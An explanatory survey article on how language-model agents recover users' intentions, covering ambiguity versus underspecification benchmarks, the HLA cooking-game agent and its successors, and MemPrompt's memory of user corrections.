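# Eliciting Human Intentions over Several Rounds: HLA, MemPrompt and Later Language Model Agents

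## What it means to recover a user's intention

Recovering a user's intention means working out what a person wants a request to achieve when its wording leaves that unclear. People do this for one another constantly, mostly without noticing. Researchers want the same from programs built on language models, which can book travel, edit files and send email for a user, and can do damage by acting on a misunderstood request.

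### Language models, prompts and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions are determined by a large set of numbers called weights, which are set during training and stay fixed in ordinary use.

The prompt is the text that the model receives each time it responds. It contains the user's request and may include a developer's standing instructions and the conversation so far. Developers often add worked examples. If the prompt shows a few requests, each followed by the correct interpretation, the model tends to interpret the next request the same way, although its weights have not changed.

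A language model agent is a program in which the model chooses actions over several steps. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent observes the state of its environment, which includes the user, chooses an action such as a reply or a tool call, observes the result, and repeats this until the task ends.

An agent that has kept notes about somebody for months cannot usefully put all of them in every prompt, so it has to retrieve a selection. A common method converts each note into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The agent converts each new request in the same way and copies the notes with the closest embeddings into the prompt. Similarity in meaning does not guarantee relevance, so the agent may retrieve a note about train seats when the request concerns a restaurant.

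### Instruction, intention and preference

Suppose Ruth types "Book the usual table for Friday." That sentence is her instruction. Her intention is what she wants this request to achieve. She wants dinner this Friday at half past seven at the Italian restaurant where she and her husband normally eat, for three people this time because her sister is visiting. Ruth also dislikes sitting near a door, in restaurants and elsewhere. That is a preference, a lasting tendency that affects many requests, and she doesn't mention it in her instruction.

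Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes between instructions, intentions and the preferences revealed by behaviour as things an AI system could aim to satisfy. Following instructions literally is the weakest of these aims, which he illustrates with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Intentions are a better target, but an agent may need background knowledge to understand them. For example, an agent can't tell which table Ruth means by "the usual table" unless it knows something about her habits.

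Gabriel also cites the philosopher Michael Bratman, whose view suggests that "recover" is not quite the right word. Bratman holds that intentions belong to plans, and that plans are typically partial, with details to fill in later. Ruth may not have thought about the time. In that case, asking her about it prompts her to decide, and her past messages could not have revealed the decision beforehand.

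Askell and Carlsmith make a finer division in *Claude's Constitution*, the document in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave. They distinguish the immediate desire behind a request from the final goal it serves, and both from "background desiderata", standards that a user holds without stating them. A programmer who asks for one bug to be fixed presumably wants the whole program to work and to stay in the same programming language, but might not mention the language even if asked about the goal. This is a problem for any method that relies on questions, because it would never occur to people to mention some of what they want.

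### Several readings, or something missing

Ruth's sentence is incomplete in two ways. The first is semantic ambiguity, where the words support several readings. "Friday", typed on a Thursday night, could mean tomorrow or the Friday after, and "the usual table" could mean the restaurant or one particular table inside it. The second is underspecification, where information needed to carry out the request as the person wants is missing. No reading of Ruth's sentence gives the number of guests.

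Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, a test of whether models can pick the right question to ask, make the distinction exact. They split the handling of a request into two stages. First the model translates the words into variables, constraints and a target variable whose value the user wants. Then it solves for the target. Their example is a sum: Janet had some eggs and ate one, so how many does she have now? With *x*₀ for the eggs she had, *x*₁ for the eggs she ate and *y* for what remains, the translation gives

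*y* = *x*₀ − *x*₁, with *x*₁ = 1.

The translation is clear, but nobody can compute *y* without *x*₀. Ambiguity arises at the first stage, when one sentence could yield several solvable problems, and underspecification at the second, when the problem is clear but a value is missing. Li and colleagues call a set of variables sufficient if knowing their values would determine the target, and the ideal questioner asks for the smallest such set. For Janet, that set contains only *x*₀. Once Ruth's agent has the right restaurant and Friday, it still needs two values, the time and the number of guests.

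Authors define underspecification differently. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark for long tasks, distinguishes it from ambiguity as Li and colleagues do, and adds a useful test that classes missing information as critical to the outcome if agents consistently fail without it. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), a study of question answering, counts ambiguous words and references as one kind of underspecification. The narrower sense is more helpful here because ambiguity and missing information differ in how easily an agent can notice them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that competing readings are visible in the request, whereas missing information leaves no trace there.

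*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 computer tasks, each written out in full and also in versions where the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models, each run under four control programs, attempted every version three times. A run succeeded if the agent finished the intended task and kept to the intended constraints. When the task was written out in full, 76.5% of runs succeeded.

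| What is unclear | Success when ambiguous | Success when missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context (which files, which sources) | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Constraints (what the agent may not do) | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Missing information did more harm than ambiguous information in every row, but two of the gaps partly reflect how the runs were set up. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask usually counted as a failure. When the researchers estimated what would have happened had each such agent received complete information, the order for goals reversed, with 36.6% when the goal was missing and 31.6% when it was ambiguous. The zero in the last row arose partly because the checks enforced rules that no agent had been told. Agents finished the work in 77.5% of those runs, slightly more often than with full information, but every finished run broke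 a rule.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues hold that an underspecified request is missing a fact about the case, while the user's intent is already clear. That fits the problem about Janet's eggs. The distinction is harder to apply to Ruth's errand, because the number of guests is both a fact about Friday and part of what she wants, and only she can supply it. A model that is good at finding the missing number in an arithmetic problem may not be good at finding out what a user wants.

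### Four routes to what is missing

**Inferring from earlier words.** On Monday Ruth told the same agent that her sister would arrive on Thursday. The agent could put the two messages together and book for three. This takes no effort from Ruth, which is its main appeal. But the sister may have other plans for Friday, and the agent's wrong guess could go unnoticed. Huang, Zhang and colleagues describe how a model can give a confident answer after silently assuming details it never asked about, and how an assumption made early in a conversation affects every later turn.

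Silent guesses are also often right, which makes them hard to study. The same researchers gave one model multiple-choice medical questions with only the opening information about each patient and no chance to ask for more. It answered 58% to 69% correctly, depending on the question set, compared with 86% to 91% when it had the full record. A correct result is therefore weak evidence that an agent learned what the person wanted, because it may have guessed what is typical.

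An agent can lower the risk by saying what it has assumed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, sorts their reactions to an incomplete query into three types: asking a question, stating an assumption and proceeding, or showing no sign of having noticed. If the agent tells Ruth, "I've booked for three, since your sister is here," she can read that in a second and object if she needs to.

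**Asking first.** The agent asks how many people the table is for and at what time. It does nothing until Ruth answers, and if she has put her phone away, someone else may take the table. One question takes little effort to answer, but many become a burden. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's account of how its models should behave, warns that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions could teach users to approve everything automatically, at which point their answers would no longer show what they want. OpenAI's default is for the model to assume that a user wants roughly what an average, reasonable person would want and to skip trivial questions. Askell and Carlsmith also list needless questions on simple tasks as a fault.

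The opposite error is to ask too little. In logic puzzles with two facts missing, Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that models underestimated how much was missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. An agent that made this error would ask Ruth about the time, treat the booking as complete and never ask for the number of guests.

**Acting and being corrected.** The agent books for two at six o'clock. Ruth sees the confirmation and writes, "No, there are three of us, and later please." She has to deal with the mistake and also explain it. The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) rates this kind of corrective feedback as highly informative but demanding for the user, and notes that feedback given after a task has ended doesn't help with that task.

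How much a misunderstanding harms Ruth depends on whether the action can be undone. A booking without a deposit is easy to change. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks to have old promotional email cleared out, and the preferred response is to propose archiving the messages, so that a misunderstanding does no lasting harm. Even when an action can be undone, the agent may learn the wrong thing from it. Ruth may not notice a mistake until she is at the restaurant, and the agent may take her silence for approval. It may also generalize too far from a correction she does make. If she says "three of us" about this Friday and the agent stores that as a preference, it could get next week's booking wrong.

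**Observing choices.** Ruth's last dozen bookings were nearly all for six o'clock, so the agent books six. This is also inference, but from what she did rather than what she said. Ruth doesn't have to do anything, but the agent needs a record of her behaviour. It can also mistake the reason for her choices. Ruth books six because the later tables have gone by the time she rings, and she would much rather eat at half past seven.

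Gabriel gives several reasons for caution about inferring aims from behaviour. Any observed behaviour is consistent with many possible aims, so observation alone cannot identify the right one. Choices also provide information only about situations the person has actually met, so a year of dinners for two reveals little about a dinner for three. And people come to want less because they have learned to expect less. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it or valuing what it leads to. Of the four routes, observing behaviour is the easiest way to gather evidence but yields the evidence that is hardest to interpret.

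### One person's wishes and many people's ratings

Language models in general use have usually already learned from the pooled preferences of many people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict those judgements, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Every user gets the same resulting weights. If most raters liked window tables, the model will tend to recommend window tables, even to Ruth, whose restaurant has its window beside the door.

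Xu and colleagues write an agent's behaviour as a policy π(*a* | *s*, *h*), the probability of taking action *a* given the state of the environment *s* and the agent's internal state *h*, which includes whatever it has gathered so far. A personalized agent, which adapts to one person during use, follows π(*a* | *s*, *h*, *p*ᵤ), where *p*ᵤ represents what user *u* prefers. The same request can then properly lead to different outcomes for different people. The representation may be only a few sentences retrieved into the prompt, in which case the weights need not change.

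Pooled ratings are plentiful and can teach general habits, such as asking when a request is unclear, but averaging them discards who wanted what. Evidence about a single user fits that user but is scarce; Xu and colleagues note that preferences people state outright are informative but sparse. A false note about Ruth harms Ruth, and she can delete it if she can see it, while a bad lesson in the model's weights affects every user and takes more training to remove. A panel of strangers can judge whether a reply is sensible but not whether Ruth wanted a table for three, so the two kinds of learning also need different tests.

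The position paper *Towards Unified Alignment Between Agents, Humans, and Environment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) groups two earlier systems, HLA and MemPrompt, as methods that draw out a person's intentions over several rounds. HLA infers what a partner wants from the commands the partner gives, while MemPrompt lets users correct a misunderstood request and stores the correction for later requests.

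## How HLA infers intentions from a partner's commands

HLA, the Hierarchical Language Agent, is a program that plays a cooperative cooking game with a person and takes their commands in ordinary language. Liu, Yu and colleagues describe it in *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (2024, first released in December 2023). The language models that were best at interpreting vague requests took seconds to respond, while players in this game act about three times a second, so HLA uses two models. A slow one interprets the partner's command, and a fast one starts acting before the slow one has finished.

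### The kitchen

The game is a modified version of Overcooked. Two players share a kitchen and fill orders for four soups, named Alice, Bob, Cathy and David. Bob Soup, for instance, needs chopped tomato and chopped lettuce. The players chop the ingredients, combine them, cook them for 15 seconds, then plate and serve the soup. If they leave a cooked soup in the pot for too long, the pot catches fire. Orders expire after 60 or 70 seconds. The players earn 15 or 20 points for each order they serve in time and lose 5 for each one that expires. A game lasts 100 seconds. The human player can pause to type a message or can speak while playing, and the agent replies in text or speech.

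Of the four maps, Ring and Bottleneck are ordinary kitchens, Quick has more orders and faster movement, and Partition separates the players so that neither can complete an order alone.

Liu and colleagues singled out three kinds of command that people give in this game and a simple program handles badly. Some specify a quantity, such as "Chop 3 tomatoes." Some are hints, such as a remark that a soup order is about to expire, which means the agent should make that soup quickly. Others refer to something said earlier, such as "one more."

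### Three parts at three speeds

The slow model, which Liu and colleagues call Slow Mind, is GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. It interprets commands and writes the agent's chat messages. Fast Mind is a compressed version of Llama2-13B-chat, a much smaller model. It chooses the agent's next task from a list of 21 "macro actions", such as "Chop Tomato" or "Serve Bob Soup". The third part, the Executor, is a hand-written script without a language model. It finds a path through the kitchen and turns each macro action into single moves up, down, left or right.

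Slow Mind works in two stages. The first, Intention Reasoning, runs once for each new command. Its prompt contains the current soup orders, the player's previous intention, the new message, and a set of rules with examples. It outputs a short, explicit instruction for Fast Mind. Under these rules, if the player offers to cook the first order and asks the agent to handle the rest, the output should be instructions to cook the other soups on the list. A message with no specific demand should become "None", and a question should pass unchanged to the next stage.

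The next stage, Chat & Assessment, runs repeatedly during play. The model summarizes what the agent has done towards the request, then writes the player a message of at most 20 words, and finally outputs yes or no to indicate whether the request has been met. An open-ended request such as "Keep chopping tomatoes" never counts as met.

At first, Fast Mind's prompt contains the player's raw words. When Intention Reasoning finishes, the inferred intention replaces them. Once Slow Mind judges the request complete, Fast Mind instead receives Slow Mind's latest chat message and uses it as a plan. This helps keep the agent's actions consistent with what it has told the player.

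A small model often chooses poor moves, so HLA doesn't simply take Fast Mind's favourite. It scores each available macro action *a* in the current state *s* by the rule

log *U*(*a* | *s*) ∝ log *P*(*a* | *s*) + α*V*(*a* | *s*)

and carries out the one with the highest score. *P* is the probability that Fast Mind gives to the action. *V* is a value that the researchers wrote in by hand for how much the action helps to fill orders. It is 0 for chopping an ingredient that no order needs, 0.5 for chopping one that is needed, 0.54 for cooking a soup on the order list, and as much as 1 for serving a soup whose order is about to expire. The weight α is smaller while a command is outstanding and larger once the agent has fulfilled it.

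The higher α is, the more the agent favors points over its partner's request, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the partner has asked for tomatoes that no order needs. Fast Mind gives "Chop Tomato" a probability of 0.6, with a value of 0, and "Cook Bob Soup" a probability of 0.1, with a value of 0.54. With α at 1, the scores are −0.51 for the tomato and −1.76 for the soup, so the agent chops. With α at 5, the soup's score rises to 0.40 and the agent cooks.

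In this rule, only *P* carries information about what the partner wants. *V* comes entirely from the researchers' knowledge of how to score well, which is a sensible default because both players presumably want points. Ruth's agent would have no such default values when booking her table.

### "Chop 3 tomatoes", then "one more"

When a player says "Chop 3 tomatoes," HLA sends the command to both models at once. Fast Mind chooses "Chop Tomato" from the raw command, typically in about a second, and the Executor walks to the tomatoes, carries one to a board and chops it. Meanwhile, Slow Mind produces something like "Chop Tomato 3 times", which replaces the raw command in Fast Mind's prompt. The prompt also lists the agent's recent actions, so Fast Mind can keep count. After the third tomato, Slow Mind should mark the request as complete. α then rises and the agent returns to the soup orders.

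The player then says "one more," without mentioning tomatoes or chopping. Intention Reasoning can infer both because its prompt contains the previous intention and a rule that a request to chop more refers to the vegetable in that intention. It should return "Chop Tomato once".

In the meantime, Fast Mind has to guess without the earlier command. The guess is easy if the agent's last few actions were all chopping tomatoes. But if the agent has since started on a Bob Soup, "one more" could just as well mean another soup, and the agent may work on the wrong task until the inferred intention arrives.

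In games with real players, Fast Mind's immediate choice usually matched the one it made after receiving the inferred intention. Liu and colleagues found that the two agreed 88% of the time in practice rounds and 84% in scored rounds. But these figures measure agreement between two parts of the same agent, so if Slow Mind misread the player and Fast Mind had made the same mistake, the case still counted as agreement.

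### Results with set commands

To see what each part of HLA contributed, Liu and colleagues built three versions, each with one part removed. The first had no Fast Mind, so GPT-3.5 chose the macro actions. The second had no Slow Mind. The third had no Executor, so its small model had to choose every move.

The HLA paper measured speed by issuing 15 commands, 20 seconds apart, during a game. It measured comprehension with 30 "complex" commands, ten from each of three kinds, and tried each one five times. An agent passed a command if it succeeded within 60 seconds in at least three of the five attempts.

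| Agent | Delay before first macro action | Average delay per move | Quantities passed | Hints passed | References passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 1.07 s | 0.08 s | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Slow Mind only | 4.16 s | 0.61 s | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Fast Mind only | 2.30 s | 0.28 s | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| No Executor | – | 0.71 s | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

HLA was clearly the quickest, but its lead was a factor of three and a half (0.28 versus 0.08 seconds), less than the order of magnitude the paper describes. The delay of 1.07 seconds is the time Fast Mind took to choose an action from the raw command. It therefore measures how soon the agent started to act, which may be before it had worked out what the player meant.

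HLA and the slow-only agent both passed seven of the ten commands that referred back to something, such as "one more" or "the third soup order", but HLA was faster. It averaged 27.8 seconds against 39.6, with each agent's three failures counted as 60 seconds each. Excluding the failures, HLA averaged about 14 seconds per command and the slow-only agent about 31. Speed probably explains part of the gap in the other columns too. GPT-3.5 presumably interpreted "Chop two onions" correctly, but an agent that waits four seconds before each task can run out of time.

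The 30 test commands were not very hard. One was "Chop 1 Onion", and some others closely resemble examples in Slow Mind's own prompt. For instance, the prompt explains how to interpret a warning that David Soup is about to time out, and the test includes the same warning about Bob Soup. The pass rate of 0.90 on hints is therefore better evidence of performance on hints the designers had anticipated than on hints in general.

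Liu and colleagues then tested Slow Mind without its Intention Reasoning stage. The pass rates were 0.80 for quantities and hints and 0.60 for references. The stage, on which HLA's claim to infer intentions rests, had therefore helped with two more commands in ten for quantities and one more in ten for each of the other kinds, a small difference with so few commands. It also saved time, since references took 40.5 seconds on average without it. Merging the two stages into one lowered the pass rates much further, to 0.50 for all three kinds. The researchers suggest that the model worked more slowly and less well when it handled several jobs at once.

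When the weaker Llama2-70B-chat replaced GPT-3.5 as the interpreter, the pass rates fell to 0.50, 0.40 and 0.40, below those of the version with no Intention Reasoning. The change also affected how HLA judged whether a request was complete, so misread intentions may not account for the whole drop. Still, the raw command was often good enough for Fast Mind, and replacing it with a wrong interpretation could only hurt performance.

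### What Slow Mind got wrong

Full HLA failed on four of the 30 commands: one hint and three references. Liu and colleagues traced all four failures to Slow Mind. A human cook would take the hint, "Why are we always short of tomatoes?", as a request or a complaint and start chopping tomatoes, but Slow Mind interpreted it as "None". After a request for one David Soup, it took "Help me with that again" to mean one Bob Soup and one Alice Soup. After a request for two Cathy Soups, it took "Can you do it again?" to mean nothing.

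The researchers also gave Fast Mind the correct intentions by hand to see whether it would then succeed. It still failed with the Cathy Soup, because it spent time on unnecessary steps. (The paper's table of these results puts this failure rate of a third under hints, where only one command had failed, so its two columns are probably the wrong way round.)

If the agent reads a request as "None", the mistake is awkward for the player because the agent carries on with the soup orders and looks busy. The player has to notice that no tomatoes are coming, realize that the agent missed the request, and repeat it more bluntly.

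HLA was better at recognizing when a request was over. This matters when a partner gives one command after another, because acting on an old command for too long can do as much harm as never understanding it. In another test, the player asked for one soup at the start of the game and then said nothing more. The agent without Slow Mind kept making that soup after the order for it had gone, while HLA made it and moved on, averaging 47 points over five games.

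### Sixty volunteers

Liu and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers and assigned 15 to each map. Each volunteer practised with HLA, the slow-only agent and the fast-only agent, then played one scored round with each.

| Map | Slow Mind only | Fast Mind only | HLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 80.9 | 92.5 | 114.4 |
| Partition | 33.0 | 57.7 | 100.3 |
| Bottleneck | 102.4 | 103.8 | 130.3 |
| Quick | 60.8 | 71.2 | 117.2 |

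HLA scored highest on every map, beating the second-place fast-only agent by 24% to 74%. Scores varied a lot, with standard deviations for HLA of about 20 points on two maps and 36 and 45 on the others. Volunteers also preferred HLA overall, by margins of more than 30 percentage points.

These results are good evidence that HLA was a better teammate than its own reduced versions, but much weaker evidence that it understood people. An agent can raise the game score by cooking quickly whether or not anyone has asked it to, and the researchers describe one volunteer on Ring who said nothing for a whole game. The volunteers ranked the agents on six points, including how quickly they responded and whether their messages matched their actions, but not on whether an agent had done what the volunteer meant. Nor did anyone score HLA's interpretations of the commands that volunteers made up themselves.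 The only direct test of interpretation used the researchers' 30 commands, and the researchers also decided the right answers.

### Inference without questions

HLA infers a person's intentions but does very little to draw them out, although Yang and colleagues classed it among the methods that do. The human speaks first, and the agent interprets the command. The full prompts, printed at the end of Liu and colleagues' paper, contain no instruction to ask the player what a command meant. Intention Reasoning has to return an interpretation every time, and its prompt rules out explanations or comments, so the model cannot report that it is unsure. The chat prompts instruct the model to write polite, enthusiastic messages about the agent's actions and plans.

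GPT-3.5 might still have included a question in one of those messages, since nothing prohibited it. But HLA could not have used the answer properly, because Intention Reasoning receives the player's new message and previous intention but not the agent's messages. If the player replied "the second one" to a question about which soup to cook next, the model would have to interpret the reply without the question.

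HLA comes closest to eliciting intentions when it announces its plans. If it says it is about to cook Bob Soup, the player can object, just as Ruth could object to a booking for three if the agent mentioned it. HLA would treat the objection as a new command. It keeps no notes on what a player tends to mean or likes to do, so a player who always leaves the chopping to the agent has to say so again in the next game.

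It may be reasonable not to ask questions in this kitchen. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) studied when people ask a clarifying question before they act, and found that a model based on expected regret fitted their choices best. In that model, people weigh how unsure they are together with how bad a mistake would be. The study also notes that questions delay action, although its experiments did not vary that delay. When orders expire in a minute, a question might take a few seconds, about as much time as an unwanted chopped tomato wastes. An unwanted soup is worse because it occupies a pot for at least 15 seconds. An agent that asked only when a whole soup was at stake might do better than HLA, but Liu and colleagues didn't test one.

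HLA acts first and explains as it goes. This suits a game where the worst outcome is a burning pot, but an experiment with physical robots suggests that people may be less comfortable with it in riskier tasks. In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, 2026), 32 people gave indirect requests to robots that either stated what they had understood or simply acted, and that interpreted the request either correctly or incorrectly. People found it least effort when the robot silently did the right thing. When it silently did the wrong thing, they had to discover and repair the misunderstanding themselves. In tasks where an error would have serious consequences, people valued a robot that confirmed its understanding, even though this meant more talk.

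### Is speed still a problem?

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are long out of date, so HLA's pass rates are little guide to how well a current model would understand "one more." The timing problem remains, however. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) tested current models on 100 small visual games that keep moving while the model thinks. GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games at normal speed, 57% when they were slowed by a factor of 64, and 75% when they paused to wait for each action. The model could therefore handle most of the games, but not at normal speed.

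When Aggarwal and Welleck let the same model run code, it wrote scripts that monitored the screen and clicked for it, and its pass rate at full speed rose from 9% to 31%. These scripts do roughly what HLA's Executor does, except that the model writes them itself. These games have no partner to understand, but cooperation doesn't appear to make real-time play easier. In *ROAR* (2026), a test of agents in multiplayer shooting games, all the models scored worse on average in real time, and the largest drop was on the cooperative level.

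In HLA, Fast Mind receives Slow Mind's interpretation only once it is complete. AgileThinker, a later agent introduced in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025), runs its slow and fast models at the same time and lets the fast model read the slow model's unfinished reasoning. The slow model keeps working on a plan from an earlier state of the game. Near the end of each time step, the fast model chooses an action using the latest state and whatever the slow model has written so far.

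Wen and colleagues tested AgileThinker on three games, including a version of Overcooked, with scores scaled from 0 to 1. As the games got harder, AgileThinker's score fell from 0.88 to 0.50, while that of an agent that only reacted fell from 0.89 to 0.15. As time got shorter, AgileThinker's score fell from 0.90 to 0.58, while that of an agent that only planned fell from 0.92 to 0.05. The experiment shows that half-finished planning is useful, but because the partner in Overcooked was a script that gave no commands, it doesn't show whether a half-finished interpretation of a person's request would also be useful.

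An agent can also save time by thinking before the person has finished. *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026) describes agents that prepare during idle moments in a conversation, which shortened their delays without making their answers worse.

### Watching the partner instead of listening

Several of HLA's successors do not rely on commands. In *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that HLA needs human input to choose its strategy, and that a small language model is a poor choice for the fast part of the agent. In their version of Overcooked, models with fewer than 20 billion parameters responded quickly but often did almost nothing useful. Every language model they tried alone scored below a simple finite-state machine, a fixed set of rules for moving from one task to the next.

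Their system, DPT-Agent, therefore uses a finite-state machine as its fast part. From time to time, a language model reads the history of the game and updates its description of the partner's habits and plans. It then writes guidelines for the agent and short pieces of code that change the machine's rules. The machine keeps the agent working however long the model takes. DPT-Agent learns about the partner from their choices, whereas HLA interprets their words.

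The researchers tested DPT-Agent with 71 students and kept 68 valid results from two maps. It averaged 111.5 points on the first map and 160.6 on the second, while a version that did not try to infer the partner's intentions averaged 103.2 and 152.0. These differences of eight or nine points are about as large as the standard errors, which ran from five to eight points, so the benefit of modelling the partner is uncertain. On the second map, students ranked the version that did not infer intentions higher, both for cooperation and for overall preference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that people may like a partner who does more of the work, in which case a student's preference does not show that the agent understood the student.

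In *DPMT*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared their agent with HLA in HLA's own kitchen. DPMT has a large model infer first what the partner knows about the game, then the partner's style of play, and finally what the partner intends to do next. A small model uses those conclusions to choose macro actions. With a human who followed a fixed strategy, DPMT outscored HLA by 121 to 99 on Ring, 101 to 60 on Bottleneck and 104 to 87 on Quick. It also did better than HLA in a second experiment with 30 participants who played as they liked.

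But the players in these experiments could not communicate with the agent, so HLA received none of the commands it was designed to interpret. The result shows that DPMT is better at guessing what a silent partner is doing, but not which agent would better understand a partner who speaks. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) leaves HLA out of its comparison altogether, on the grounds that HLA's chat channel and modified kitchen would make it impossible to compare the scores fairly.

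Game scores are an indirect test of whether an agent has recovered an intention. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) tests this more directly by tracking how much probability a robot assigns to a person's hidden goal after each action it observes. In a pilot with human participants, the full system needed 5.2 steps on average, compared with 6.4 for a version that did not infer the partner's goal and 10.2 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. This test works because somebody fixed the goal beforehand, which is rarely possible outside an experiment.

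### Spoken commands in a commercial game

*F.A.C.U.L.* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the games company Tencent, is the closest successor to HLA as an interpreter of commands. It added a computer-controlled teammate to the shooting game *Arena Breakout: Infinite*. Players can tell the teammate through a microphone, for example, to take cover behind a particular tree. A small model first splits the command into actions and targets and estimates its own confidence. If its confidence is low, the command goes to a larger language model. Another component then finds the right tree.

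HLA sends every command to both of its models, whereas Tencent's system uses its larger model only when that seems necessary. In a test on 2,550 commands from real games, the small model alone chose the right action 74.9% of the time and the larger one alone 90.8%. The combination reached 88.6% and passed only 402 commands to the larger model. It took longer on average to interpret a command than the larger model alone (470 milliseconds instead of 392), but the same hardware could process 813 commands a second instead of 245. The complete system, including the search for the target, was right 87.2% of the time and responded in about 613 milliseconds.

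Wei and colleagues also had better evidence than Liu and colleagues. Players gave each response a thumbs up or a thumbs down during the game, so the person who gave the command judged whether the teammate had carried it out. For the failures, experienced players working as annotators decided what the teammate should have done. The annotators may have misjudged what the player wanted, but the player had already established that the response was wrong.

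Unlike HLA, this system estimates its own uncertainty, and an agent needs such an estimate to decide when to ask the player a question. But the system uses it only to choose between models, and never asks the player to clarify an unclear command.

Groholski, Gu and Gopalan (2026), in *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue*, who cite HLA as earlier work, do make uncertainty a reason to speak. Their Overcooked agent keeps a probability for each possible division of the tasks between itself and its partner, and it sends a message when

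−Σ *P* ln *P* ≥ ε ln *N*,

where *N* is the number of possible divisions. The left side is the entropy of the agent's beliefs. It is 0 when the agent is certain and reaches ln *N* when all the divisions seem equally likely, so ε, a number between 0 and 1, sets how unsure the agent must be before it speaks. When the agents could see the whole kitchen, talking made little difference. When parts of it were hidden, the agent that could talk finished 18 time steps sooner on average than the one that could not. There were only six runs in each condition, and the partners were other agents, not people.

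An uncertain agent announces which task it believes it and its partner are each doing, then treats the partner's announcements as evidence for or against that belief. Groholski and colleagues acknowledge that their agents cannot ask questions, negotiate, or repair a misunderstanding.

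## How MemPrompt stores corrections and reuses them

*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) added a memory of users' corrections to GPT-3, a large OpenAI language model from 2020 that would have been too expensive to retrain after every mistake. (The conference version is titled *Memory-assisted prompt editing to improve GPT-3 after deployment*.) GPT-3 misread simple questions that current models understand, so its scores are now of historical interest. The method is still worth studying because designers of later memory systems face the same choices about what to store and when to use it.

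### An understanding the user can correct

Many earlier systems that accepted corrections assumed the user knew the right answer. Madaan and colleagues found this paradoxical, since someone who knows the answer has little reason to ask. They therefore had GPT-3 respond to each question *x* with an answer *y* and a short statement *u* of how it had understood the question.

In MemPrompt's main example, a user asks "What word is similar to good?" and GPT-3 replies that the homophone of good is "wood". A homophone is a word that sounds the same, and the user wanted a synonym. Here *u* is "the homophone of good" and *y* is "wood". The user can tell from *u* alone that GPT-3 has misread the question. Seeing *u* matters more when the answer is hard to judge. A person learning English may not know whether "prudent" is a good synonym for "provident", but she knows whether she was asking about meaning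 or sound.

Unlike HLA, MemPrompt shows users how it has interpreted their request, so they can say whether it is right.

GPT-3 writes its understanding, *u*, before its answer, *y*, usually within the same sentence, so the answer tends to follow from the understanding. But Madaan and colleagues warn that the model may state a wrong understanding and still answer correctly, or the reverse, though they found such cases rare in their tests.

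### From "good" to "surprised"

The user responds to "wood" by explaining that "similar to" means "with similar meaning". Madaan and colleagues call this feedback *fb*. MemPrompt saves the pair (*x*, *fb*) in a table, with the misunderstood question as the key and the feedback as the value. The feedback helps with later questions. In the published example, GPT-3 only acknowledges the correction, so the user would have to ask again to get a synonym for "good".

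Next, someone asks "What word is similar to surprised?" MemPrompt looks for the stored question with the closest embedding, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. For word questions, the threshold for reusing feedback is 0.9. Suppose the new question scores 0.94 against the stored question about "good". MemPrompt attaches the stored feedback to the new question, and GPT-3 answers that the synonym of surprised is "amazed". If the best match had scored 0.7, GPT-3 would have received the question alone.

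GPT-3 also learns from the prompt how to use an attached clarification. The prompt for questions about word meanings and sounds contains ten worked examples. Five are plain questions with answers. In the other five, the question comes with a clarification, such as "when I ask for like, I want a synonym", and the answer begins by restating it, as in "the synonym for provident is". GPT-3 therefore copies the clarification into its stated understanding and answers accordingly.

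The feedback in this example explains what a phrase means, so it can help with many later questions. Other corrections, such as Ruth's "there are three of us", apply only to the current request, but MemPrompt would store them in the same way. *MindMemOS* (2026), a more recent memory system, keeps corrections that concern only the current task out of its long-term memory. If a correction applies only in certain situations, it saves those conditions with the correction.

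### Older work on reminding

The idea of storing a correction with the mistake that prompted it comes from AI research of the early 1980s. Riesbeck (1981), in *Failure-Driven Reminding for Incremental Learning*, described a model of how adults learn gradually from stories. When one of the model's rules for understanding a story fails, the model attaches a record of the failure and its correction to that rule. It retrieves the record the next time the rule fails. Roger Schank, whose theory of reminding Madaan and colleagues also cite, argues in *Failure-driven Memory* (1999) that the ability to learn comes from the ability to find the past experience most like the present one.

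MemPrompt stores a correction under the wording of the question, whereas Riesbeck's model stores it under the rule that failed. This difference mattered because two questions can be misunderstood for the same reason without sharing any words. Riesbeck's model also changes a rule once its exceptions form a recognizable class, while MemPrompt only adds more pairs to its table.

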